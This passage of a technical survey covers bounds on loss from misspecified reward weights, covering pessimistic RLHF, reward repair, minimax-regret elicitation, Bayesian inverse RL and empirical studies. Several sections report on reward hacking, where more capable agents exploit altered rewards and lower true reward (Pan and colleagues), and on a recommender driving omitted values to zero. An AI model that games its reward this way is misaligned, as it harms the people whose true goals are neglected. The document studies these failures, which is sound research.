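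To prove a general guarantee, suppose that the set contains the true weights, and measure all values relative to v. The chosen policy is then worth at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of π*. That score falls short of the true value of π* by at most 2f‖μ* − v‖, so

loss ≤ 2f‖μ* − v‖, in the inverse norm

Only the best policy's features appear here, so the data need to cover that policy but not every policy that might look attractive by mistake. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the same point for an agent choosing among several options. If the agent picks the option with the highest average reward, it may pick one that it has tried only a few times and that scored well by luck. Ranking the options by a lower confidence bound instead removes that advantage. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their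 guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same limit on coverage.

The choice of v matters more than the example suggests. Only one comparison links A and B with C and D, so there is little evidence about which pair is better. Setting v to zero makes C the baseline and counts the uncertainty against A and B. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B's. With that choice, the algorithm would pick A and lose 1 even when the comparison of B with C gave the correct result. The theorem still holds, but its bound of about 6 guarantees nothing. Pessimism favours whatever resembles the baseline, so it helps only if the baseline is close to a good policy.

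For tasks with many steps, people can compare whole runs, and x becomes the difference in the runs' total features. The guarantee still holds if the developer knows the dynamics, but κ can shrink exponentially with the length of the run. When the reward is a neural network, the set of plausible weights is hard to compute, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalizing departures from a reference policy can have a similar effect. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that explicit pessimism may be unnecessary with such a penalty.

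### Errors that more data can't remove

All of this assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where no reward in the developer's family is exactly right. The data are numerical ratings of answers from a reference policy. Let ε be the smallest average squared error that any reward in the family achieves on those answers.

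The average squared error can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large. If an answer makes up a share p of the data, its squared error is weighted by p in the average. When the average is ε, the error on that answer can therefore be as large as √(ε/p), or √(Cε) with C = 1/p. For example, if ε = 0.0001, the typical error is 0.01, but the error on an answer that appears 1% of the time could be 0.1.

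In the general definition, C is an average of 1/p over prompts. For a pessimistic policy, p is the share of the best answer. For a policy that maximises the fitted reward, p is the share of the rarest answer that scores highest under some reward in the family.

Lee and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this loss in the worst case. For suitable C and ε, and with rewards between 0 and R, every method has some true reward for which its expected loss is at least

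(1/48)(√(Cε) + R√(C log₂|F|/N))

where N is the number of ratings and |F| the number of rewards in the family. The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first remains. In the proof, a rarely sampled answer is slightly better than the common one for some prompts and slightly worse for others, in a pattern that no reward in the family can represent. There are so many prompts that the ratings hardly reveal which is which, so any method must largely guess. The number of prompts in the construction grows with N. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the loss would persist in one fixed task with ever more data.

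Some errors of this kind disappear when the developer fits differences between ratings. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts are equally common and have the same two possible answers. The same answer is better by 1/8 on both prompts, but both answers to the first prompt get an extra 3/4. The reference policy gives the better answer 25% of the time on the first prompt and 75% on the second, so the better answer averages 0.31 in the data and the worse one 0.56. A model that ignores the prompt and fits the ratings directly therefore scores the worse answer higher, and a policy that follows it loses 1/8 every time. Fitting differences within each prompt leads to the right choice because the extra 3/4 cancels.

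Neither approach is always better for linear rewards, because fitting differences discards information when few pairs differ in the features that matter. Lee and colleagues tested both on 1,000 prompts, using a language model's internal features and scores from three existing reward models. Fitting differences gave a lower loss for all three reward models when each prompt had 64 or more rated answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced the loss by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

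### Choosing comparisons to repair a reward

A developer who can still collect comparisons should choose pairs whose differences lie in directions that Σ covers poorly. Zhu and colleagues suggest the pair whose difference x has the largest norm under Σ⁻¹. But some of these directions don't affect which policy is best, so comparisons along them would be wasted.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that someone has written by hand and learn a correction to add to it. Their method repeats three steps:

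1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask which is better, a run of this policy or a run of a reference policy.
3. Refit the correction to all the answers so far.

The comparisons cover the behaviour that the current reward produces, which is where an error in the weights does harm. With the estimate (1, 0.3), the delivery robot drives fast. If the reference policy drives slowly, people prefer the slow run 90% of the time, although its estimated reward is 2.3 lower than the fast run's. A few such answers are enough to show that the weight on damage should be larger.

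The refitting also assumes that the original reward errs by overrating bad behaviour. If the original reward ranked a pair correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero on both runs. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the worse run's score and leaving the better run's score unchanged. This bias fades over the rounds in case the assumption is false.

When a run's value is linear in known features, a variant of the method is guaranteed a total loss that grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Among the policies that could still be optimal given the data, this variant finds the two whose feature expectations are furthest apart in the inverse norm. It compares those two, or the trained and reference policies if they could also be optimal and are nearly as far apart.

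The experiments used the simpler three-step version above because searching for the most uncertain pair is impractical with neural networks. They covered four simulated tasks from Pan and colleagues, including insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns, and the preferences were also simulated. In every task, the final policy was better than the reference policy and did at least as well as all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. Each result averages only three training runs, and in the insulin task, performance eventually fell when the agent trained longer on the repaired reward.

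Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the simpler version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free preferences, but the simulated preferences were random draws from the Bradley–Terry model.

### When the unknown is a matrix

People may find two outcomes hard to compare when one is faster and the other safer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this difficulty as information by letting the person answer that the first outcome is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. An unknown matrix M, with a row of weights for each objective, replaces the single weight vector, and an outcome with total features φ has the list of values Mφ.

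Their model extends Bradley–Terry. The sum of the differences over all objectives determines how likely a person is to prefer one outcome to the other, and the spread of the differences determines how likely the person is to call the outcomes incomparable. With N comparisons, the best-fitting model's error in predicting the answers, measured by KL divergence, shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. But the likelihood can have several peaks, and an optimiser that stops at a lower one may leave an extra error that doesn't shrink with more data. The upper bound on this extra error is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable".

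Even exact answer probabilities don't fully determine M. Suppose one outcome beats another by 3 on the first of three objectives and ties on the rest, so the differences are (3, 0, 0). Differences of (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same spread, so the model gives them the same answer probabilities, although only the second case involves a conflict. Drago and colleagues prove that the data identify the sum of the rows of M if the comparisons are varied enough. With k features, this takes at least k(k+1)/2 different feature differences, compared with k for a single weight vector. With two objectives, the rest of M is known except for its scale and which row is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections are also possible.

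A policy that is optimal for the equally weighted objectives under the learned matrix is therefore also optimal under the true one. The guarantees are weaker for unequal weightings. With two objectives, a policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, though the two weightings may differ. If the learned matrix understates the conflict between the objectives by half, a developer who asks for weights of 70% and 30% gets the best policy for true weights of 60% and 40%, or 40% and 60% if the rows are swapped. With three objectives, weightings far from equal may give policies that are only approximately efficient, meaning that another policy could be better on every objective, but only by a limited amount.

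## Computing a tighter bound for a particular task

A designer who knows a task's dynamics can calculate a much tighter bound for that task than the standard one, even without a single best estimate of the weights. The designer needs only a set W that contains the true weights, such as a range for each weight or all the weights that agree with people's answers so far.

### Maximum regret and minimax regret

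Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the loss regret and define it in three stages:

- The regret of a policy π under weights w is V*(w) − w·μ(π), the best value under w minus the policy's own.
- The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over all the weights in W.
- The minimax regret of W is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

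They describe the problem as a game in which the designer chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then chooses weights from W and a rival policy to make the rival's lead as large as possible. This largest lead is the policy's maximum regret. If it is δ, the policy loses at most δ whichever weights in W are the true ones. The designer can calculate the maximum regret of any policy, including one written by hand.

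Since V* is convex, so is the regret of a fixed policy, and so when W is a polytope, the regret is largest at one of its corners. If three weights each lie in a known range, for example, W has eight corners, and solving the planning problem at each one gives the exact maximum regret.

### The robot with an uncertain damage weight

Suppose the delivery robot's speed weight is 1 and its damage weight lies between 0.6 and 1.2. This W has only two corners. Medium driving is best at 0.6, where it is worth 5.6, and slow driving is best at 1.2, where it is worth 3.8.

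| Policy | Loss at 0.6 | Loss at 1.2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Idle | 5.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Medium with probability 2/3, otherwise slow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A designer who trained the robot on 0.9, the middle of the range, would get medium driving, with a guaranteed loss of at most 0.6. For the same estimate, the width bound is 3 and the standard bound is 8.49.

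The random mixture in the last row achieves the minimax regret of 0.4. A higher probability of medium driving would increase the average loss when the true weight is 1.2, and a lower probability would increase it when the true weight is 0.6. The 0.4 limit applies only to the loss averaged over the random choice. If the true weight is 0.6 and the robot picks slow driving, it loses 1.2.

Most earlier work on planning with uncertain models used a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Here that policy is slow driving, which is worth at least 3.8 whatever the damage weight, but its maximum regret is twice that of medium driving. Maximin compares the styles only at a damage weight of 1.2, where they all do badly, so it doesn't account for how much better medium driving would be at lower weights.

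### Solving larger problems

Regan and Boutilier allow a separate unknown reward for each state and action. Even a task with 10 states and 5 actions then has 50 unknowns, and if each lies in a range, W has about 10¹⁵ corners. Instead of checking them all, their algorithm builds up a short list of the adversary's moves, each consisting of a reward and a rival policy:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the moves on the list. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.
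2. Find the adversary's best reply to that policy. If it causes no more regret than step 1 found, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to step 1.

Step 1 restricts the adversary, so its answer is at most the minimax regret. Step 2 computes the true maximum regret of one policy, which is at least the minimax regret. When the two values are equal, that policy has the lowest possible maximum regret.

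For the robot, suppose the algorithm starts with medium driving. The adversary replies with a damage weight of 1.2 and slow driving, for a regret of 0.6. Against that move, the best policy is slow driving, with a regret of 0. The adversary then replies with a damage weight of 0.6 and medium driving, for a regret of 1.2. Against both moves, the best policy is the mixture, with a regret of 0.4, and the adversary has no move that raises it.

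Step 2 is the hard part because the adversary chooses the rewards and the rival at the same time. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each state and action that shows whether the rival takes that action. Letting these variables be fractions makes the program much faster to solve, and in random tasks the resulting error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%. But the faster version can miss the adversary's best reply, so it may underestimate the regret. A designer who needs a guarantee can get one by calculating the final policy's maximum regret exactly.

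The rival is always optimal for some reward in W, so another approach is to list all such policies in advance. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, did this for tasks with 64 states. The average number of policies rose from 2 with two unknown reward parameters to 6,116 with eight, which took about 22 hours on average to find. The number of states mattered much less.

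A partial list of policies can be enough, because if the best policy on the list is never more than ε below V*, the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* uses this bound and finds the largest shortfall by checking the corners of the regions where each listed policy is best, much as optimistic linear support does. As people answer questions and W shrinks, the algorithm drops policies that can no longer be optimal to make room for others.

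Sometimes the designer learns the true weights just before the agent starts, but can prepare only a few policies in advance, perhaps because each one needs approval. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) choose the best k policies for a finite list of possible tasks. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 when policies can't be random, so no fast algorithm is likely to solve every case. In their tests, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. For the robot, preparing both medium and slow driving removes all regret.

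### Asking only the questions that matter

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to decide which questions to ask people about their rewards. Each question is whether one reward is at least some value b, and the answer limits that reward's range to one side of b.

Suppose the robot's true damage weight is 0.8 and the designer asks whether it is at least 0.9. The answer is no, which leaves the range from 0.6 to 0.9. Medium driving is best throughout that range, so the maximum regret falls to zero after one question, even though the range is still half its original width. If the answer had been yes, the minimax regret would have been 0.2. Asking whether the weight is at least 1.0, where medium and slow driving tie, would have reduced the maximum regret to zero with either answer.

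Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing the next question. The simpler is to ask about the reward with the widest range. The other is to multiply each range by how often the minimax policy or the adversary's rival policy collects that reward, and ask about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the current regret, so the second method gives it no weight.

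They tested both methods on 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, using a simulated person who always answered correctly. With the second method, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after 50 questions, but the rest were needed to prove it. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% for the first method, which reduced the regret more slowly.

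A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. The method reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions, and its questions covered only 12% of the combinations. Questions guided by maximin policies covered 68%.

These savings apply to one task. If the dynamics change, a reward that no good policy used to collect may become important, and the range for its weight will still be wide. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to avoid this problem, because the supply of donor hearts and the patients who need them change over time. People compare hypothetical results of the whole allocation system, including ones no current policy could achieve, until the weights themselves are accurate. This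 took about 40 questions per person. Under the combined weights, the current US policy achieved 66% of the best value possible in hindsight, and a policy optimised for those weights achieved 95%.

### Matching a demonstrator's features

An agent can also get a guarantee with hardly any information about the weights, by behaving like someone who already does the task well. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations. For any weights w, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

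|w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

The standard bound multiplies an error in the weights by a limit on the features. Abbeel and Ng instead multiply an error in the feature expectations by a limit on the true weights, which they assume have length at most 1. If the agent's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is then also within ε of the demonstrator's for any true weights that satisfy this assumption.

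Their algorithm finds such a policy in rounds. In each round, it looks for the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms all the agent's stored policies by the widest margin, then trains a policy for those weights and stores it. Once the margin is at most ε, some random mixture of the stored policies has feature expectations within ε of μ_E. The weights in each round correspond to the adversary's reply, and they may never come close to the true weights.

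Suppose a demonstrator drives the robot at medium speed and the robot uses the mixture of medium and slow driving. The mixture's feature expectations are (7, −3), a distance of 1.41 from the demonstrator's (8, −4). The true weights (1, 0.8) have length 1.28, so the bound on the loss is 1.81, but the robot loses only 0.2. The bound is much larger than the loss because it also covers weights that reward damage.

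The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so an agent that copies a poor driver may drive poorly. The agent also has to estimate μ_E from a limited number of demonstrations. For k features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that

2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the agent's value to be within ε of the demonstrator's with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sum of the weights' absolute values is at most 1. With eight features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,200 demonstrations.

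### Sampling plausible weights

The bounds so far treat all possible weights as equally serious threats, even those that would make the demonstrations very surprising. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum instead give each weight vector a probability. They start from a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the loss. They then assume that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

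exp(c × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. With c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed actions gives, after rescaling, the posterior, which measures how plausible each weight vector is after the demonstrations.

The bound then takes three steps:

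1. Draw weight vectors w₁, …, w_N from the posterior. A random walk does this, solving a planning problem for each vector it considers.
2. For each one, calculate the loss of the agent's policy as if those weights were the true ones.
3. Sort the losses and report one near the top.

With 500 samples, Brown and Niekum use the 483rd smallest loss to bound the 0.95 quantile, the loss that 95% of the posterior doesn't exceed. The 475th smallest estimates this quantile directly but could be too low by chance, while the 483rd is at least the true quantile with about 95% confidence. This confidence level accounts only for the error from using a finite number of samples, not for a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

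The first two steps also work with a posterior from comparison data. A designer can use the bound to improve a policy as well as evaluate it. In a small navigation task, one demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy for the most likely weights went through red squares. Brown and Niekum changed the action in one state at a time, whenever doing so lowered the 0.99 quantile of the loss, and the resulting policy avoided red squares.

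### Tests on grids and a highway

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with an earlier statistical bound by Syed and Schapire, which depends on the number of demonstrations but not on what the demonstrator did. They used 200 random grids of 81 squares with eight types of terrain, perfect demonstrations and γ = 0.9.

| Demonstrations | Bound on the 0.95 quantile | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
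| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The quantile bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. According to the paper, the statistical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, though the printed formula gives about 11,800 for these settings, which is also impractical. No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, because the rewards of two squares differ by at most 1 and 1/(1−γ) is 10. The statistical bound is therefore useless with fewer than about 200 demonstrations, whereas the quantile bound rules out more than 90% of the possible range after one demonstration.

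They also ranked three policies for a simulated highway after one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car. For comparison, they used a worst-case feature bound, which is the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the policy's discounted totals for any one feature. This is a tighter version of Abbeel and Ng's bound for weights whose absolute values sum to 1.

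| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | Bound on the 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case feature bound ranks the safe policy last, behind the policy that tries to hit cars. The safe policy spends most of its time in one lane and the demonstrator didn't, so the worst-case weights are nonzero only for the lane features. Collisions take up few steps, so even frequent ones make a smaller difference to the feature totals. The quantile bound ranks all three policies correctly because the demonstrator kept steering away from other cars, which would be unlikely if collisions didn't affect the reward.

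A robot can use the same kind of bound to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), bounds on a normalised version of the loss came close to zero within five or six demonstrations on a grid of 25 squares with four features.

A robot can also choose which demonstrations to request. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requests the demonstrations expected to reveal most about where the current policy chooses badly. The paper proves an upper limit on the expected number of requests before the loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, c = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. In a test on a 100-square grid, a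 variant of the method met the same criterion within 50 requests, each for a single action. Like the standard bound, the theorem shows that the method works but is far too loose to predict how well.

### What the quantile depends on

The robot example shows how much the assumed demonstrator matters. Suppose the true damage weight is 1.1, the designer's prior is uniform between 0.6 and 1.2, and the demonstrator chooses a driving style with c = 1. Slow driving is best, but this demonstrator picks medium driving 42% of the time. If the robot copies that choice, the robot's true loss is 0.3.

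The 0.95 quantile of the loss is 0.47 if the designer assumes the correct c, and this is a valid bound. If the designer instead assumes c = 50, which describes a nearly perfect demonstrator, the quantile is zero. Such a demonstrator would almost never choose medium driving when the damage weight is above 1, so the posterior rules out the true weight after one mistake.

Brown and Niekum found the same failure on their grids when each action of the demonstrator had a 20% chance of being random. With c = 50, the bound was often below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case feature bound. But a designer who doesn't know how noisy the demonstrator is can't be sure which value of c to use, and Brown and Niekum leave that choice to future work. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues also assume that c is known.

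The prior matters too, especially when there are few demonstrations. If the robot's designer lets the damage weight go up to 2 instead of 1.2, the quantile for c = 1 rises from 0.47 to about 2.1, because one demonstration of medium driving makes high damage weights less likely but doesn't rule them out.

There may be no right value of c, because people don't make mistakes at random. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives less pessimistic results for rewards fitted by maximum likelihood, with conditions for stability as well as instability. Either way, you can't tell from the quantile bound that the model is wrong.

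Approximating the posterior adds another source of error. The random walk is too slow for large tasks, so researchers have developed faster methods. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 100 random grids by checking how often a 90% interval for a square's reward contained the true value. Intervals from an earlier fast method contained it only 52% of the time. Intervals from the paper's own method, which first infers the values of actions and then derives the rewards from them, contained it 90% of the time, about the same as slow sampling. The new method also learned to play two Atari games from the screen image, but there was no exact posterior to check it against in those games.

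## Agents trained on wrong weights

A bound limits how large the loss can be, but it doesn't predict the loss of a particular trained agent. Researchers measure that loss by training agents on altered weights and scoring their behaviour with the original ones.

### More capable agents

In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote nine altered rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

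Four of the nine rewards had the right features and only the wrong weights.

| Simulation | Weight set too low | Did larger networks earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| Pandemic | Public health | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No |

The other five rewards used wrong or restricted features, and four of them lowered the true reward. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the theory, in which many weight errors don't lower the true reward.

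The Riverraid weights did cause harm in a second test, which varied training time instead of network size. The true reward rose at first, then fell as training continued. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the agent could control its acceleration. Finer control left the altered reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

A larger network or finer control gives the agent more policies to choose from, which can add corners to the polytope of feature expectations. If a new corner scores highest under the estimated weights but poorly under the true ones, the true reward drops as soon as the agent finds it, and tests on a weaker agent may not reveal this drop beforehand. The jump is like the one at a tie, except that the weights stay fixed while the set of policies grows.

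The paper gives neither the exact weights nor the best achievable true reward, so its results can't be compared with the standard bound. It also tests a way to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. For two traffic rewards with wrong weights, the detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. For a pandemic reward that left out political costs, it did so 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Each test used at most 13 policies.

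### A narrow range of good weights

Weights can also steer an agent without retraining. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) start with a trained network that proposes movements, then nudge each proposal in the direction that lowers a weighted sum of costs.

In one test, a simulated arm moves a rod between six posts. The arm is penalized more the closer the rod gets to a post and the further it strays from a requested route. The route penalty has a weight of 1. With a weight of 0 on the post penalty, the arm reached the goal without touching a post in 35% of runs. With a weight of 1, it did so in every run. With weights from 10 to 1,000, it did so in 90% of runs but largely ignored the requested route.

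The best weight also depended on the step size, which sets how far each nudge moves the proposal.

| Weight on avoiding posts | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |

Doubling all the weights here has the same effect as doubling the step size, because each nudge is the step size times the weighted sum of the two costs' gradients. Starting from a weight of 1 and a step size of 16, doubling both weights would cut the success rate from 93.3% to 55.6%. The same change would not affect an agent that fully optimises its reward, and the standard bound covers the effect only as part of ε, the allowance for imperfect optimisation.

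In a smaller simulation similar to the fork example, Jia and How tried 20 combinations of weights for avoiding walls and lawns, and only five prevented all collisions with walls. With a wall weight of 30, a lawn weight of 3 was safe, but with a lawn weight of 10 the path hit a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

Their alternative gives the first cost strict priority by recalculating its weight at every nudge so that the cost doesn't rise. On 60 simulated deliveries, its routes crossed an average of 2.6 metres of lawn, compared with 6.3 to 6.8 metres for the three best fixed weightings. A long trip can cross much more lawn than a short one, so no fixed weight suited every trip. However, the strict-priority routes were about 9 metres longer. Strict priority also makes sense only if no saving in the second cost could justify an increase in the first.

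### Reward weights in language models

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually combine them in a weighted sum with fixed weights (*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, 2026). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes such training in enough detail to compare the results with the bound. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards, each 0 or 1, for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The table shows results for GRPO, a common training algorithm.

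| Weights (accuracy, brevity, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Each figure is an average over the saved versions of the model that no other version beat on all three objectives.

Suppose the first weights are the true ones and the last are the estimate. The weight error has length 0.31 and B is √3, so the standard bound for a single answer is 1.06. This bound guarantees nothing, because the total reward can't exceed 1. The version for features between 0 and 1, which uses the ℓ1 norm, gives a bound of 0.5.

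The model trained on the wrong weights did slightly better on all three measures. The loss as defined can't be negative, so the effect of the weights must have been smaller than the variation from imperfect training. Lu and colleagues ran the same comparison with three algorithms and two sets of training settings. Moving from the first weights to the last raised accuracy in three cases and lowered it in three, by no more than 0.015. Switching the algorithm from GRPO to REINFORCE while keeping the first weights lowered accuracy by 0.043 in one set of runs.

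The weights probably mattered so little because the rewards hardly conflict for this model. If one policy is nearly best on every feature, almost any positive weights will lead to it. A model trained only for accuracy and one trained only for clarity remained similar throughout training, though one trained only for brevity drifted away from both. With two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were less accurate, so the choice of weights should matter more for them.

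*MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained with six rewards to write case reports on rare diseases. Four versions, trained from the same starting model with different reward weights, had average evaluation scores between 70.65 and 71.68. Setting the weight of one reward to zero lowered the average to 69.83.

The stated weights may also differ from the ones that take effect in training. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's total reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are correct and equally brief, they differ only in clarity. The weight on clarity then multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

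*SAW* (2026) describes a related problem, in which different combinations of rewards get identical normalised values. In a group of two answers, for example, totals of 0 and 1 give the same result as totals of 0 and 2. A variant called GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them. Another difficulty is that the bound assumes fixed features, but the brevity reward in the experiment by Lu and colleagues compares each answer with the average length of earlier ones, so the standard for brevity changes during training.

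### Similar totals, different behaviour

Two policies can have nearly the same feature expectations but behave very differently. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) look for such pairs among policies trained for different weights. They use a neural network to turn recordings of each policy into a point, with similar behaviour placed close together. They then check whether policies with similar totals on the objectives are also neighbours in behaviour. A score of 1 means that the neighbours match.

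The score was 0.99 for 80 policies of a simulated running cheetah and about 0.95 for 160 policies of a one-legged hopper. It was only about 0.5 in a treasure hunt designed to separate the two, where a submarine can earn similar returns by going left or right.

Even the hopper had exceptions. Two of its policies had similar totals for forward progress, jump height and effort, but one lunged forward with large movements while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. All the hopper's policies came from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

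If two policies have similar feature expectations, reweighting those features can't make their values differ much unless the weights are very large. A designer with good reason to prefer the upright hopper must therefore care about something the reward leaves out.

### Missing features

A missing feature has an estimated weight of zero, so its weight error equals its true weight in magnitude. If the i-th feature is missing, it adds 2|w*ᵢ|Bᵢ/(1−γ) to the version of the bound that doesn't depend on units. The bound still holds, but it can't fall below this amount, however accurate the other weights are.

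The delivery robot loses 2.8 when its reward leaves out damage, the same as when damage has a weight of 0.3. The loss gets no larger because even fast driving does limited damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens without such a limit.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. The agent's reward depends on only some of them. Limited resources prevent the agent from raising every attribute forever. If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute left out of the reward must be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward.

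Their example is a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes can't go below zero, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and its reward counts only the first two. It ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which lowers the true value from 16 to 14.1. It may pass through the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 20, on the way. The final loss relative to that best state is 5.9, and the standard bound on the loss for this single choice is 28.3.

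The loss is limited here because every allowed state lies within 10 of zero. Without such a bound, a robot could choose any speed x and cause damage of x²/10. If speed and damage both have a true weight of 1, with damage subtracted, the robot's true value is x − x²/10, which peaks at 2.5 when the speed is 5. The value is −20 at a speed of 20 and −900 at a speed of 100. A robot whose reward omits damage keeps accelerating, so its true value falls without limit.

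If damage were only x/2, the true value would be x/2, and ignoring damage would do no harm at any speed. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separates the two cases by the condition that, for every number u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be impossible or bad. The theorem covers rewards that are continuous and increase with each attribute they include. It states that the condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

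They also give a condition that is easier to check, based on an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra value gained per unit of resource spent on it. The theorem applies if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and it approaches zero.
- Both the total value and the total resource use are sums of separate contributions from the attributes.
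- Raising any attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

In a linear reward, each additional unit of an attribute adds the same value, so the attribute's sensitivity can fall only if each additional unit requires giving up more than the last.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a suitable reward is a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to stop an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A second remedy is to have a person keep updating the reward to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. In the recommendation example, the system should pursue revenue and engagement at first, and the person should stop it at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities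 are equal.

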